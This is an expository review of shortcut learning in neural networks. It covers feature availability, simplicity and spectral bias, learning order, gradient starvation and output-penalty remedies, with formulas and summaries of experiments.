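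A defender of the statistical explanation could reply that a network receives pixels, not the identity of the bird, so the background does add information if the network's bird detector is unreliable. That is reasonable, but it changes the explanation, because reliance on a shortcut would then depend on how hard each feature is to extract as well as how well it predicts the label.

### Predictivity and availability

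*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) had already tested a small network on data with an easy feature and a difficult one. The network could get the easy feature from a weighted sum of the input, but had to combine several input values to get the difficult one. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network used it more and the difficult one less, even when the easy feature was still less reliable.

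In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the predictivity and availability of features independently. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

To build each example, they chose a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and drew two numbers, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core (intended) feature $z_c$, from a normal distribution centred on the label's side of zero:

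$$\begin{bmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{bmatrix} \Big|\, y \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\left(\begin{bmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{bmatrix}, \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\right).$$

The predictivity $\rho_i$ of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label, so a larger $\mu_i$ makes the feature more predictive. A predictivity of 0.9 requires a $\mu_i$ of about 1.28. The 0.6 means that the two features' errors tend to occur together, unlike in the worked example.

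They then combined the two numbers into a single input with 100 dimensions,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The amplification factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ control availability. Multiplying the shortcut by 64 makes it a much larger part of the input but no better at predicting the label, and a classifier can cancel the change by dividing one weight by 64. The Bayes-optimal decisions therefore stay the same. If a network's decisions change, the statistics of the two features cannot be the reason.

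To measure reliance on the shortcut, the team tested each trained model on a grid of 900 points covering all combinations of the two features. With $\hat y_i$ equal to 1 if the model chooses the positive label for point $i$ and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

A model's reliance is 1 if it uses only the shortcut, −1 if it uses only the core feature and 0 if it uses both equally. Shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier, so a model has no bias if it uses the shortcut only as much as the statistics justify.

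### When availability overrides predictivity

Hermann and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 3,200 examples, keeping the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. When the shortcut was equally predictive but more available, the network relied on it more. With enough amplification, it also favoured a less predictive shortcut, showing a clear bias when the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and 64 times the amplification. The optimal classifier for that dataset gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut.

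Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias on the same data. Networks with a single hidden layer were relatively unbiased if that layer was linear, but biased if it used ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, or another common nonlinear function. Making the core feature harder to recover, by passing it through several layers of a random network, also increased the bias.

In an image version of the experiment, the shortcut was the colour of a circle and the core feature was the colour of a square. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even though the colour was no more predictive. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the bias towards the circle persisted even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more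 of a photograph than the animal does.

Hermann and colleagues then tested ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird matched the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell on images where the bird and background conflicted, much further than it would for an optimal classifier using both. They conclude that the background is more available than the bird. On its own, this argument is circular, because they infer availability from the reliance on the background that availability is supposed to explain.

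Their follow-up tests avoid the circularity. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on the conflicting images, even though the background was just as predictive as before. A similar test on CelebA, with "attractive" as the label and smiling as the irrelevant feature, is harder to interpret because the people who labelled the photographs may well have counted a smile as part of being attractive.

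Availability also seems to matter in language models. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) argue in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that whether a fine-tuned model uses a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature after pretraining and on the evidence in the fine-tuning data. This fits BERT's failure on HANS, since MultiNLI has few counterexamples to the overlap heuristic.

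### What the kernel analysis proves

Hermann and colleagues support their experiments with a mathematical analysis based on the neural tangent kernel. The kernel takes two inputs and measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. In a very wide network the kernel stays almost constant during training, which makes the trained network much easier to analyse.

They calculated how sensitive the network's predictions are to a small rescaling of each feature. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a two-layer ReLU network they can differ, and the difference has the same sign as

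$$a_s^2\mu_s^2 - a_c^2\mu_c^2,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_c$ are the amplification factors. The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of $a$ and $\mu$. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the values of $\mu$ are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the shortcut has more influence once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the core feature.

The paper concludes that shortcut bias is inevitable in such nonlinear networks, but the proof relies on several simplifications. It replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that the examples of each class lie very close together. In that limit, both features predict the label almost perfectly. The result establishes the direction of the bias but doesn't show that it is large.

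Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the assumption of tightly packed examples, which they consider unrealistic. They analyse data that falls into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Let cluster $k$ contain a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, with mean $\mu_k$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ as the other clusters. If the means are perpendicular, a linear network trained on squared error gives the direction of cluster $k$ a weight of size

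$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the cluster means have length 1, and a majority cluster has 45% of the examples while a minority cluster has 5%. If the variance is 0.01, their weights are 0.98 and 0.83. If the variance is 1, their weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the majority cluster has more than six times the influence. Linear networks can therefore favour shortcuts too.

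This doesn't directly contradict Hermann and colleagues, who varied how much a feature was amplified rather than the share of examples that support it. It is also closer to the statistical explanation than it looks, because these weights are the best linear fit to the training distribution.

Lim and colleagues also propose a way to measure availability in real datasets. They calculate how closely a set of labels aligns with the kernel, which indicates how quickly the network can fit those labels. In Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut scored higher than the true labels. But they had chosen the shortcut labels from the network's predictions, so the comparison is partly circular. Their test on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner is less circular because they chose the patch in advance. The patch's availability increased as they enlarged it from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels.

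### How much data a complex feature needs

Availability explains why a network might use a less predictive feature, but not how the amount of training data affects the choice. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, address this by treating learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the inputs. You could send a rule $p$ for predicting the labels, followed by enough information to correct its errors. For $N$ examples, the expected length of the message in bits is

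$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's description. The second term is the rule's average cross-entropy loss, in bits, times the number of examples. An ideal compressor uses the rule with the smallest total.

A complex rule has a large fixed cost but a lower cost per example. It becomes worthwhile when

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{\ell_{\text{simple}} - \ell_{\text{complex}}},$$

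where $\ell$ is a rule's average loss in bits. Suppose that colour matches the label 75% of the time, which leaves a loss of 0.81 bits per example, while a digit's shape determines the label completely. If the rule for shapes takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it pays off after about 1,230 examples. If colour matches the label 95% of the time, using shape saves only 0.29 bits per example, and the switch comes at about 3,500.

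The same calculation applies to Waterbirds. The background matches 95% of the 4,795 training labels, so a perfect rule for recognising the birds would encode the labels in about 1,370 fewer bits than a rule based on the background. An ideal compressor would still use the background if the bird rule took more than 1,370 extra bits to describe. Pretraining could shorten that description, because a pretrained network already has many of the features the bird rule needs.

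The account predicts that a learner with very little data will memorise examples or use a simple shortcut. With more data, the learner should switch to the intended feature if that feature predicts the label better. If the intended feature is noisy, still more data should eventually make the learner switch again, to a complex rule that exploits unreliable cues, which would make the model less robust. This second switch leads to the Bayes-optimal predictor from the statistical explanation.

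In one test, Marty and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network on coloured digits. Colour matched the label 75% of the time, while shape predicted it perfectly. The network relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large.

In the second test, 15% of the labels contradicted the digit's shape. Colour and a pattern of pixels along the image's edge together predicted every label. The pattern indicated whether the colour's meaning was reversed, as it was in half the images. There were 50 patterns for each meaning, so the network had to memorise all 100 to use colour. It relied on shape when trained on a moderate amount of data, and on colour and the patterns when trained on a large amount.

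The researchers predicted when these switches would happen by training networks on each feature separately, with the other features shuffled. They estimated the length of a rule's description from a network's extra loss on new examples before it had fully learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They found when the switches actually happened by shuffling one feature at a time in the test images and recording how far accuracy fell.

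Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976, and the values were close. Making colour less reliable made the first switch happen earlier, and adding more edge patterns delayed the second. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it includes only rules that use one kind of feature at a time.

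This is good evidence that learning curves for separate features can predict which one a network will use when they occur together. It doesn't explain why colour takes fewer examples to learn than shape, since the estimated description lengths come from training the same kind of network. The evidence also comes from a single artificial task, and real features are rarely so easy to separate.

More data doesn't always produce the predicted switch. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained fully connected networks and transformers on parity features. A parity feature depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, and it becomes less available as the string of bits gets longer. With two features and at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the best feature, as the compression account predicts.

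Paren then combined five short features, each right 60% of the time, with one longer feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly. But they struggled to use the perfect feature once it had ten or more bits, unless the weak features had only two bits each. An unlimited supply of new examples helped the fully connected network, but the transformer often did worse and still failed to learn the perfect feature when it was long. Other experiments in the paper suggest that more varied data slows the transformer's training. The compression account doesn't cover this failure, because it assumes that the learner finds the shortest description, however long the search takes.

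## Why is the easy cue learned first?

At each step, gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, without searching for the shortest description of the data. A network can therefore learn two equally predictive features at very different speeds. In a small enough model, you can calculate the difference by hand.

### The first step of training

The linear model of Puli and colleagues is one example, with a single shortcut and a single intended feature. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is a list of numbers,

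$$x = [\,Bz,\; y,\; \delta\,].$$

The first number is the shortcut. Its sign $z$ matches the label with probability $\rho$, and $B$ sets its size. The second number is the intended feature, which always equals the label. The rest, written $\delta$, are random noise. Puli and colleagues set $\rho = 0.9$ and $B = 10$, and used 298 noise values.

The model predicts the sign of the weighted sum $w\cdot x$. Its logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy loss for two labels, is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$. When all the weights are zero, the model gives each label a probability of one half, and gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

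$$-\nabla L(0) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\,x\,] = \left(\frac{B(2\rho-1)}{2},\; \frac12,\; 0\right).$$

The factor $2\rho - 1$ appears because a share $\rho$ of the examples push the shortcut's weight up and the rest push it down. The noise averages out, apart from small chance fluctuations in a finite sample.

The first step is therefore proportional to 4 for the shortcut and 0.5 for the intended feature. Their effects on the output differ even more, because the model multiplies each weight by the size of its feature. The shortcut contributes $4 \times 10 = 40$ and the intended feature $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, a ratio of 80.

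With a learning rate of 0.01, one step raises the probability of the correct label from 50% to about 60% for majority examples, where the shortcut is right. For minority examples, the probability falls to about 40%, even though another feature available to the model predicts the label perfectly.

In general, the shortcut's contribution grows faster when $B^2(2\rho - 1) > 1$. Size is squared because it affects both the gradient and the output. When $\rho = 0.9$, the shortcut's contribution grows faster if the shortcut is more than 1.12 times as large as the intended feature. If the two are the same size, the intended feature's contribution grows faster, but only by 0.5 to 0.4. Reliability has a limited influence because $2\rho - 1$ cannot exceed 1, while size has no upper limit.

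### From two cues to a network

The same competition occurs in very wide networks. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analysed such networks on the assumption that separate parts of the network process the two features. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training examples in the majority groups. Let $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature in the neural tangent kernel. At the start of training, their contributions to the output grow at the rates

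$$\frac{\beta_s(2\alpha-1)}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\beta_c}{2},$$

so the shortcut leads when $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$. The two-cue model is a special case with $\beta_s = B^2 = 100$, $\beta_c = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, for which the condition becomes $80 > 1$.

Fazla and Hashemi prove that under this condition the expected loss initially falls for the majority groups and rises for the minority groups. When feature strengths vary between examples, the loss on some minority examples can instead fall from the first step. In the two-cue model, this would happen for a minority example if its shortcut were less than an eighth of the size of its intended feature.

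The condition is hard to check on photographs, because nobody knows the two strengths in advance. Fazla and Hashemi instead followed a ResNet-50 as it trained on Waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes through the training data), they recorded its average output for landbirds on land when given the whole image, only the bird, and only the background. The output for the background levelled off much sooner than the output for the bird. This is fairly direct evidence that the network learned the background first, although it comes from a single group in which both cues indicate the same label.

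In a nonlinear network, an early lead can feed on itself. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network whose units cube their inputs. Each training example consists of three patches in any order, containing the core feature, the shortcut and noise. Early in training, a unit's response $r$ to a feature grows roughly in proportion to its own square:

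$$\frac{dr}{dt} = A r^2, \qquad r(t) = \frac{r_0}{1 - A r_0 t}.$$

Suppose both responses start at the same $r_0$, but $A$ is twice as large for the shortcut. By the time the shortcut's response reaches infinity under the formula, the core feature's response has only doubled. In practice, growth slows once the network classifies most examples correctly, but by then the shortcut's response is much larger than the core feature's. Deng and colleagues prove that at this stage the network's predictions follow the shortcut alone, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

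In their analysis, where $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ now stand for the sizes of the shortcut and core features, the network learns the shortcut first if $\beta_s^3(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c^3$. In Waterbirds, where $\alpha = 0.95$, the background would need to be only about 4% stronger than the bird. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first even when the groups are unbalanced. If the groups are perfectly balanced, the gradient for the shortcut is zero from the start.

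Cubing the inputs keeps the mathematics manageable, but standard networks don't do it. Still, a similar order appears in deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. In these networks, gradient descent learns the components of the task one at a time, from strongest to weakest. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that an idealised version of the Muon optimiser does not learn them in this way.

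### Simplicity as the number of cuts

In these models, a single number can represent a cue's strength, but an image background isn't easy to learn just because its pixel values are large. Researchers therefore more often speak of simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple functions of the input even when complex ones predict as well or better. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points out that the literature uses several non-equivalent definitions of simplicity.

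Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, count the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as possible with a given feature. One piece is enough for a linear feature, because all the positive examples lie on one side of zero and all the negative ones on the other. A "5-slab" feature needs four pieces, because the classes alternate in five bands.

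Their first dataset had 50 features, one linear and the rest 5-slab, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled features in the test data, replacing a feature's value in each example with its value from another example chosen at random. This keeps the values realistic but removes their connection to the label. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure when the classes are balanced, as it does on the related AUC used for chest X-rays.

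Scrambling the linear feature cut the score to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the network's raw outputs. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and a wide network did the same with 249 slab features. The networks could have learned the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the linear feature was absent.

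The networks preferred the simplest feature even when every feature required a nonlinear boundary. When one feature was a 5-slab and the others were 7-slabs, the networks relied entirely on the 5-slab.

An image version, MNIST-CIFAR, placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other paired the digit 1 with a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images. All four used only the digit, and scrambling the photographs had no effect. This is weaker evidence of a bias because the digits are also easier to classify accurately. GoogLeNet, one of the four, scored 95.4% from the vehicles alone.

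Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones, adding noise to the linear feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy while the 7-slab features remained perfect. Six fully connected networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples, and about 50% after the linear feature was scrambled. Networks of the same sizes had scored 100% when trained on the slabs alone. The six networks' training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had memorised many of the examples they couldn't classify from the linear feature.

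The compression account of Marty and colleagues could fit this result. The noisy linear feature leaves the label completely uncertain in 10% of examples, so a slab rule would save only 0.1 bits per example. It would shorten the total description only if the number of examples were more than ten times the rule's extra length in bits.

The first gradient step may explain why a network finds the linear rule first. Take a 3-slab feature whose value is 0 in one class and either $-1$ or $+1$, equally often, in the other. Its average is zero in both classes, so if a linear model starts from zero weights, the first step leaves that feature's weight at zero. Shah and colleagues prove a related result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. After a few large steps, the weights on a linear feature have grown substantially, while those on a 3-slab feature have hardly moved from their random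 starting values.

These experiments require researchers to decide beforehand which feature is simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, avoid this by checking whether a network depends on only a few directions in the input space. They combine the part of one input that lies along those directions with the remaining part of another. If the output matches the one for the first input, the network doesn't use the remaining part. They count this as simplicity bias if a second network can classify accurately from the part the first doesn't use. They found this in networks trained on Waterbirds and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, though a network that uses few directions doesn't necessarily use the background in the Waterbirds images.

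### Low frequencies first

Another measure of simplicity is how rapidly a function changes as its input changes. Any reasonably well-behaved function is a sum of waves, and a function made up mostly of low-frequency waves varies slowly. Networks tend to learn the low-frequency parts first, which is called spectral bias.

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as large as the lowest-frequency one. In the two-cue model the larger feature always has the advantage, but here the network learned the smaller waves first, so size cannot be the only thing that makes a pattern easy to learn.

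A theoretical analysis, *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), finds that the time needed to learn a component of frequency $k$ grows as $k^2$, so a component of frequency 50 would take about a hundred times as long to learn as one of frequency 5.

Spectral bias is consistent with Shah and colleagues' results, since the label changes several times across the range of a slab feature but only once across that of a linear feature. It also helps explain why networks can learn useful patterns before they memorise noise. When Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits, the network's error against the true labels fell early in training, then rose as the network fitted the noise. Low-frequency noise harmed performance more because the network fitted it readily.

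The frequency of a function differs from the frequency of detail in an image. Elephant skin contains a lot of fine detail, but the output of a function that detects it can still change smoothly from one image to the next. Spectral bias therefore doesn't contradict the finding that image networks rely on small local patterns. How hard a given frequency is to learn also depends on the data. Rahaman and colleagues found that networks learn high frequencies more easily when the inputs lie on an intricately curved surface within the input space.

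### Averages before combinations

Simplicity can also describe the information a network takes from its data. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) argue in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that networks first use the average input for each class, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later more complicated relationships. They call this distributional simplicity bias.

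They derived the order for a perceptron, a network with a single unit. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average inputs for the two classes and $\Sigma$ describes the variation within classes, the weights first point in the direction of $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ and then turn towards

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

This second direction gives less weight to features that vary a lot among examples of the same class. The direction then shifts further to reflect relationships among more than two input values. The decision boundary stays straight throughout, so the function never becomes more complex by Shah and colleagues' measure.

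The first stage matches the gradient step in the two-cue model. The class averages differ by 16 for the shortcut and 2 for the intended feature, and dividing these differences by 4 gives the steps of 4 and 0.5. The second stage favours the intended feature because it does not vary within a class, while the shortcut has a within-class variance of 36. The shortcut's advantage should therefore be greatest at the start, and a further explanation is needed for why it survives to the end of training.

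To test the order in larger networks, Refinetti and colleagues made three imitations of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The crudest matched only each class's average pixel values and how pairs of pixels vary together, and its images look nothing like real objects. Image generators produced the other two, which were more realistic. They trained ResNet-18 on each version from the same starting weights and tested each trained network on real photographs.

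| Training images | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Averages and pairwise variation only | About 50 |
| Images from a simpler generator | About 1,000 |
| Images from a better generator | About 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, then, the network gained nothing measurable from object shapes beyond what averages and pairwise variation could supply. A ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet learned in the same order, only faster, so random starting weights aren't the cause. A vision transformer, which has no convolutions, also learned in this order. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) extends the finding to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

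A background of water probably shifts the average colour of an image, while recognising a bird's beak requires combining many pixels. Learning averages before such combinations would therefore help a network learn the background first, though Refinetti and colleagues did not test shortcuts.

### Learning order in text

Language models show a similar progression. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that earlier research found a model's predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of three-word sequences. In language inference, a single word such as "nobody" can indicate the label, while working out who paid whom requires several words and their order, so a model should learn the single-word cue first.

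In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) tried to measure this order by giving each MultiNLI training example a shortcut score. Half the score depended on whether either of the two words that most influenced a trained BERT model was among the 5% of words most strongly associated with a label. The other half depended on whether the model gave the same answer after one epoch as it did at the end of training, and relied on similar words both times.

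Du and colleagues divided the examples into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half and trained BERT for one epoch, first on one half and then on the other, checking its accuracy ten times. When the high-scoring half came first, accuracy rose quickly, then fell when training moved to the low-scoring half. They infer that models also learn shortcuts first in ordinary training, where the examples come in random order.

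The test is partly circular, because examples whose influential words settle early get a higher score. The accuracy checks also used ordinary MultiNLI examples, which contain the same artefacts, so learning an artefact would raise accuracy. Du and colleagues also kept BERT's weights fixed during the first epoch and trained only the classifier on top. Their result may therefore reflect which cues are easy to read from BERT's existing representations more than the order in which BERT itself changes.

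*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) used two synthetic datasets built with labels showing whether each question had a shortcut solution. This makes for a cleaner comparison because the labels did not depend on a trained model's behaviour. Models learned to answer the shortcut questions earlier than the challenging ones. A high proportion of shortcut questions also hindered models from learning more sophisticated reasoning later.

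If simple cues come first, longer training might reduce reliance on them. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) found that longer training improved performance on examples where the two texts share many words, including the overlap part of HANS. This fits the idea that models learn simple cues first, but comparing the final behaviour of models trained for different lengths of time is less direct evidence than tracking the order of learning within one run.

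### Simple patterns or common patterns?

The apparent bias towards simplicity may partly be a bias towards common patterns. Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns happen to be common, either in nature or because of how people collect data.

Some of the evidence fits this idea. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found that spectral bias in image networks is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. In MultiNLI, word overlap is both simple and very common, so BERT's reliance on it fits both explanations. The formulas for the first steps of training also depend on how common the shortcut is, since it gains strength as the majority groups grow.

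However, how often a cue appears cannot explain the results of the controlled experiments. In Rahaman and colleagues' experiments, all the waves were present across the whole range of inputs, and the network still learned the slow ones first. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks used a noisy linear feature that was informative in 90% of examples, even though the slab features were informative in all of them.

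A cue can also be rare in the training set and still decide the model's answer wherever it appears. Du and colleagues added an unusual quotation mark to 10% of the entailment examples in MultiNLI, or about 3% of the training set, so every training example with the mark was labelled entailment. When they added the mark to every example in a hard test set, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, labelled all of them as entailment.

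Shah and colleagues' networks learned the slab features when the linear feature was absent. When it was present, they didn't use the slabs even by the end of training, including where the linear feature was noisy, so its presence must have hindered them from learning the slabs. Even a strong bias towards simple features in early training doesn't fully explain this result, because it would only have delayed learning the slabs.

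## How does a cue learned early hold back the intended feature?

Learning a shortcut first does harm mainly when the network never goes on to learn the intended feature, as happened in Shah and colleagues' experiments. One explanation is that examples the network already classifies correctly contribute very little gradient, so once the shortcut handles most of the training examples, little gradient is left for learning the intended feature.

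### How the gradient runs out

Let $m$ be the network's output multiplied by the label, which is $+1$ or $-1$, so that $m$ is positive when the network is right. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and the size of its slope is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

This number multiplies everything that the example contributes to the gradient, for every weight in the network. It falls from 0.5 at an output of 0 to 0.0067 at an output of 5, about 75 times smaller, regardless of which feature produced the output. If the network recognises a photograph of a cow from the grass, that photograph therefore adds almost nothing to what the network learns about cows.

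Examples on which the shortcut fails keep a large gradient (0.993 at an output of $-5$), but they are rare. In Waterbirds they make up 5% of the training set.

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. They studied a small network and a class whose examples all contain one feature, while only a share $q$ of them also contain a second. Neither feature ever occurs in the other class, so each is conclusive evidence. Training stops when the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, an example containing only the second feature then gets a probability of at most

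$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-q\log\left((1-\delta)/\delta\right)}}.$$

If $q = 0.1$ and training continues to 99% confidence, the limit is 61%. Continuing to 99.99% raises it only to 72%.

Much of this gap comes from rarity. A feature that appears in a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the updates, and would lag even if the gradients never shrank. Shrinking gradients widen the gap and make further progress very slow.

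The same team brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph in a collection, then trained a standard network on them. The network classified new photographs with the same alteration perfectly but scored 43.2% on unaltered ones, worse than guessing. The team attributes this to brightness appearing more frequently than whiskers or outlines. But brightness is also much easier to learn, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

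### From frequent features to strong ones

Pezeshki and colleagues, in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), extended the idea from frequent features to strong ones. In their simplest example, two classes of points form two crescents in a plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, a two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points.

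The curve did not return with longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture or any of three common regularisation methods. The horizontal coordinate alone had brought the loss close to zero, which left almost no gradient for learning from the vertical one.

Their theory covers very wide networks and uses the same kernel approximation as Hermann and colleagues. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$, and $z_j^*$ is the network's response to it at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

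$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

meaning that a stronger feature $i$ leaves the network less responsive to feature $j$. The main theorem says that this happens to the weaker of two features when the same examples contain both, at least if the overlap is small. In a numerical check with two examples, the team raised the first feature's strength from 2 to 6 and kept the second's at 2. The response to the first went up and the response to the second went down.

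This mechanism differs slightly from the one the name describes. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns the network's final responses and does not explicitly show gradients diminishing during training. Weight decay also contributes by giving training a definite end point, at which the features compete for a limited total weight size.

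Starvation can be useful when the test data come from the same source as the training data, because ignoring the weaker features may protect a network from overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Once a network has learned to follow the arrows, nothing in training pushes it to learn chess, even though every game in the book contains the information it would need.

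### Penalising confident outputs

If confident outputs cause the starvation, discouraging them should relieve it. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore replaced weight decay with a penalty on the outputs themselves, which they call spectral decoupling:

$$\sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-y_i f(x_i)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i f(x_i)^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss on each example is lowest at an output of about 1.6 on the correct side, a confidence of 84%. A feature that is strong in some examples and weak in others can't produce this same output for every example by itself, so other features become worth learning. But if a shortcut already does, the penalty adds no reason to learn anything else.

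The penalty was tested on Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts the training labels better than its shape does but usually points to the wrong label in the test set. It was compared with invariant risk minimisation, which needs separate training sets that differ in how reliably the shortcut predicts the label.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 23.7% |
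| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Penalty on outputs | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The penalised network had still learned the colour. On images with the colour but no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network, so both were using the colour to predict the wrong label. But only the ordinary network made these predictions with high confidence. In the penalised network, the digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour when a digit was present.

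This result is weak evidence about starvation. Colour is the better predictor in training, which is enough to explain why an ordinary network follows it. Pezeshki and colleagues also chose the penalty's settings using the test set, where the colours are reversed, as researchers have done for other methods on this benchmark.

On CelebA, a modified penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. This version pulls the outputs towards a target value instead of zero, with a separate target and strength for each class. The team chose these four settings to maximise worst-group accuracy. Blond hair is much rarer than dark hair in this dataset, so some of the gain may come from correcting that imbalance.

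Tuning was also a problem in an independent test. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) planted a shortcut in images of prostate tissue by cutting small squares out of 25% of the benign training images and 2.5% of the cancerous ones. In the test set, every cancerous image had the squares and no benign image did. Networks trained with weight decay scored 75.2%, and networks trained with the modified penalty scored 83.7%. When all the training images had the squares, so that the squares predicted nothing, the score was 87.5%. The simple penalty did not help, however, and the modified one worked only after extensive tuning on the test set. Small changes to its settings made it much worse.

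### Shortcuts of graded difficulty

If starvation holds back the intended feature, an easier shortcut should delay that feature more, because the network learns the shortcut sooner. Qiu, Kuang and Goel tested this in *Complexity Matters* (2024), using features whose difficulty they could control. Each input was a string of bits, written as $+1$ or $-1$. One group of bits determined the label, and another determined a shortcut that matched the label in a fraction $\rho$ of the examples.

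In some experiments both features were parities, which become much harder to learn as the number of bits grows. In others they were staircase functions, based on sums such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$, which a network can learn one term at a time.

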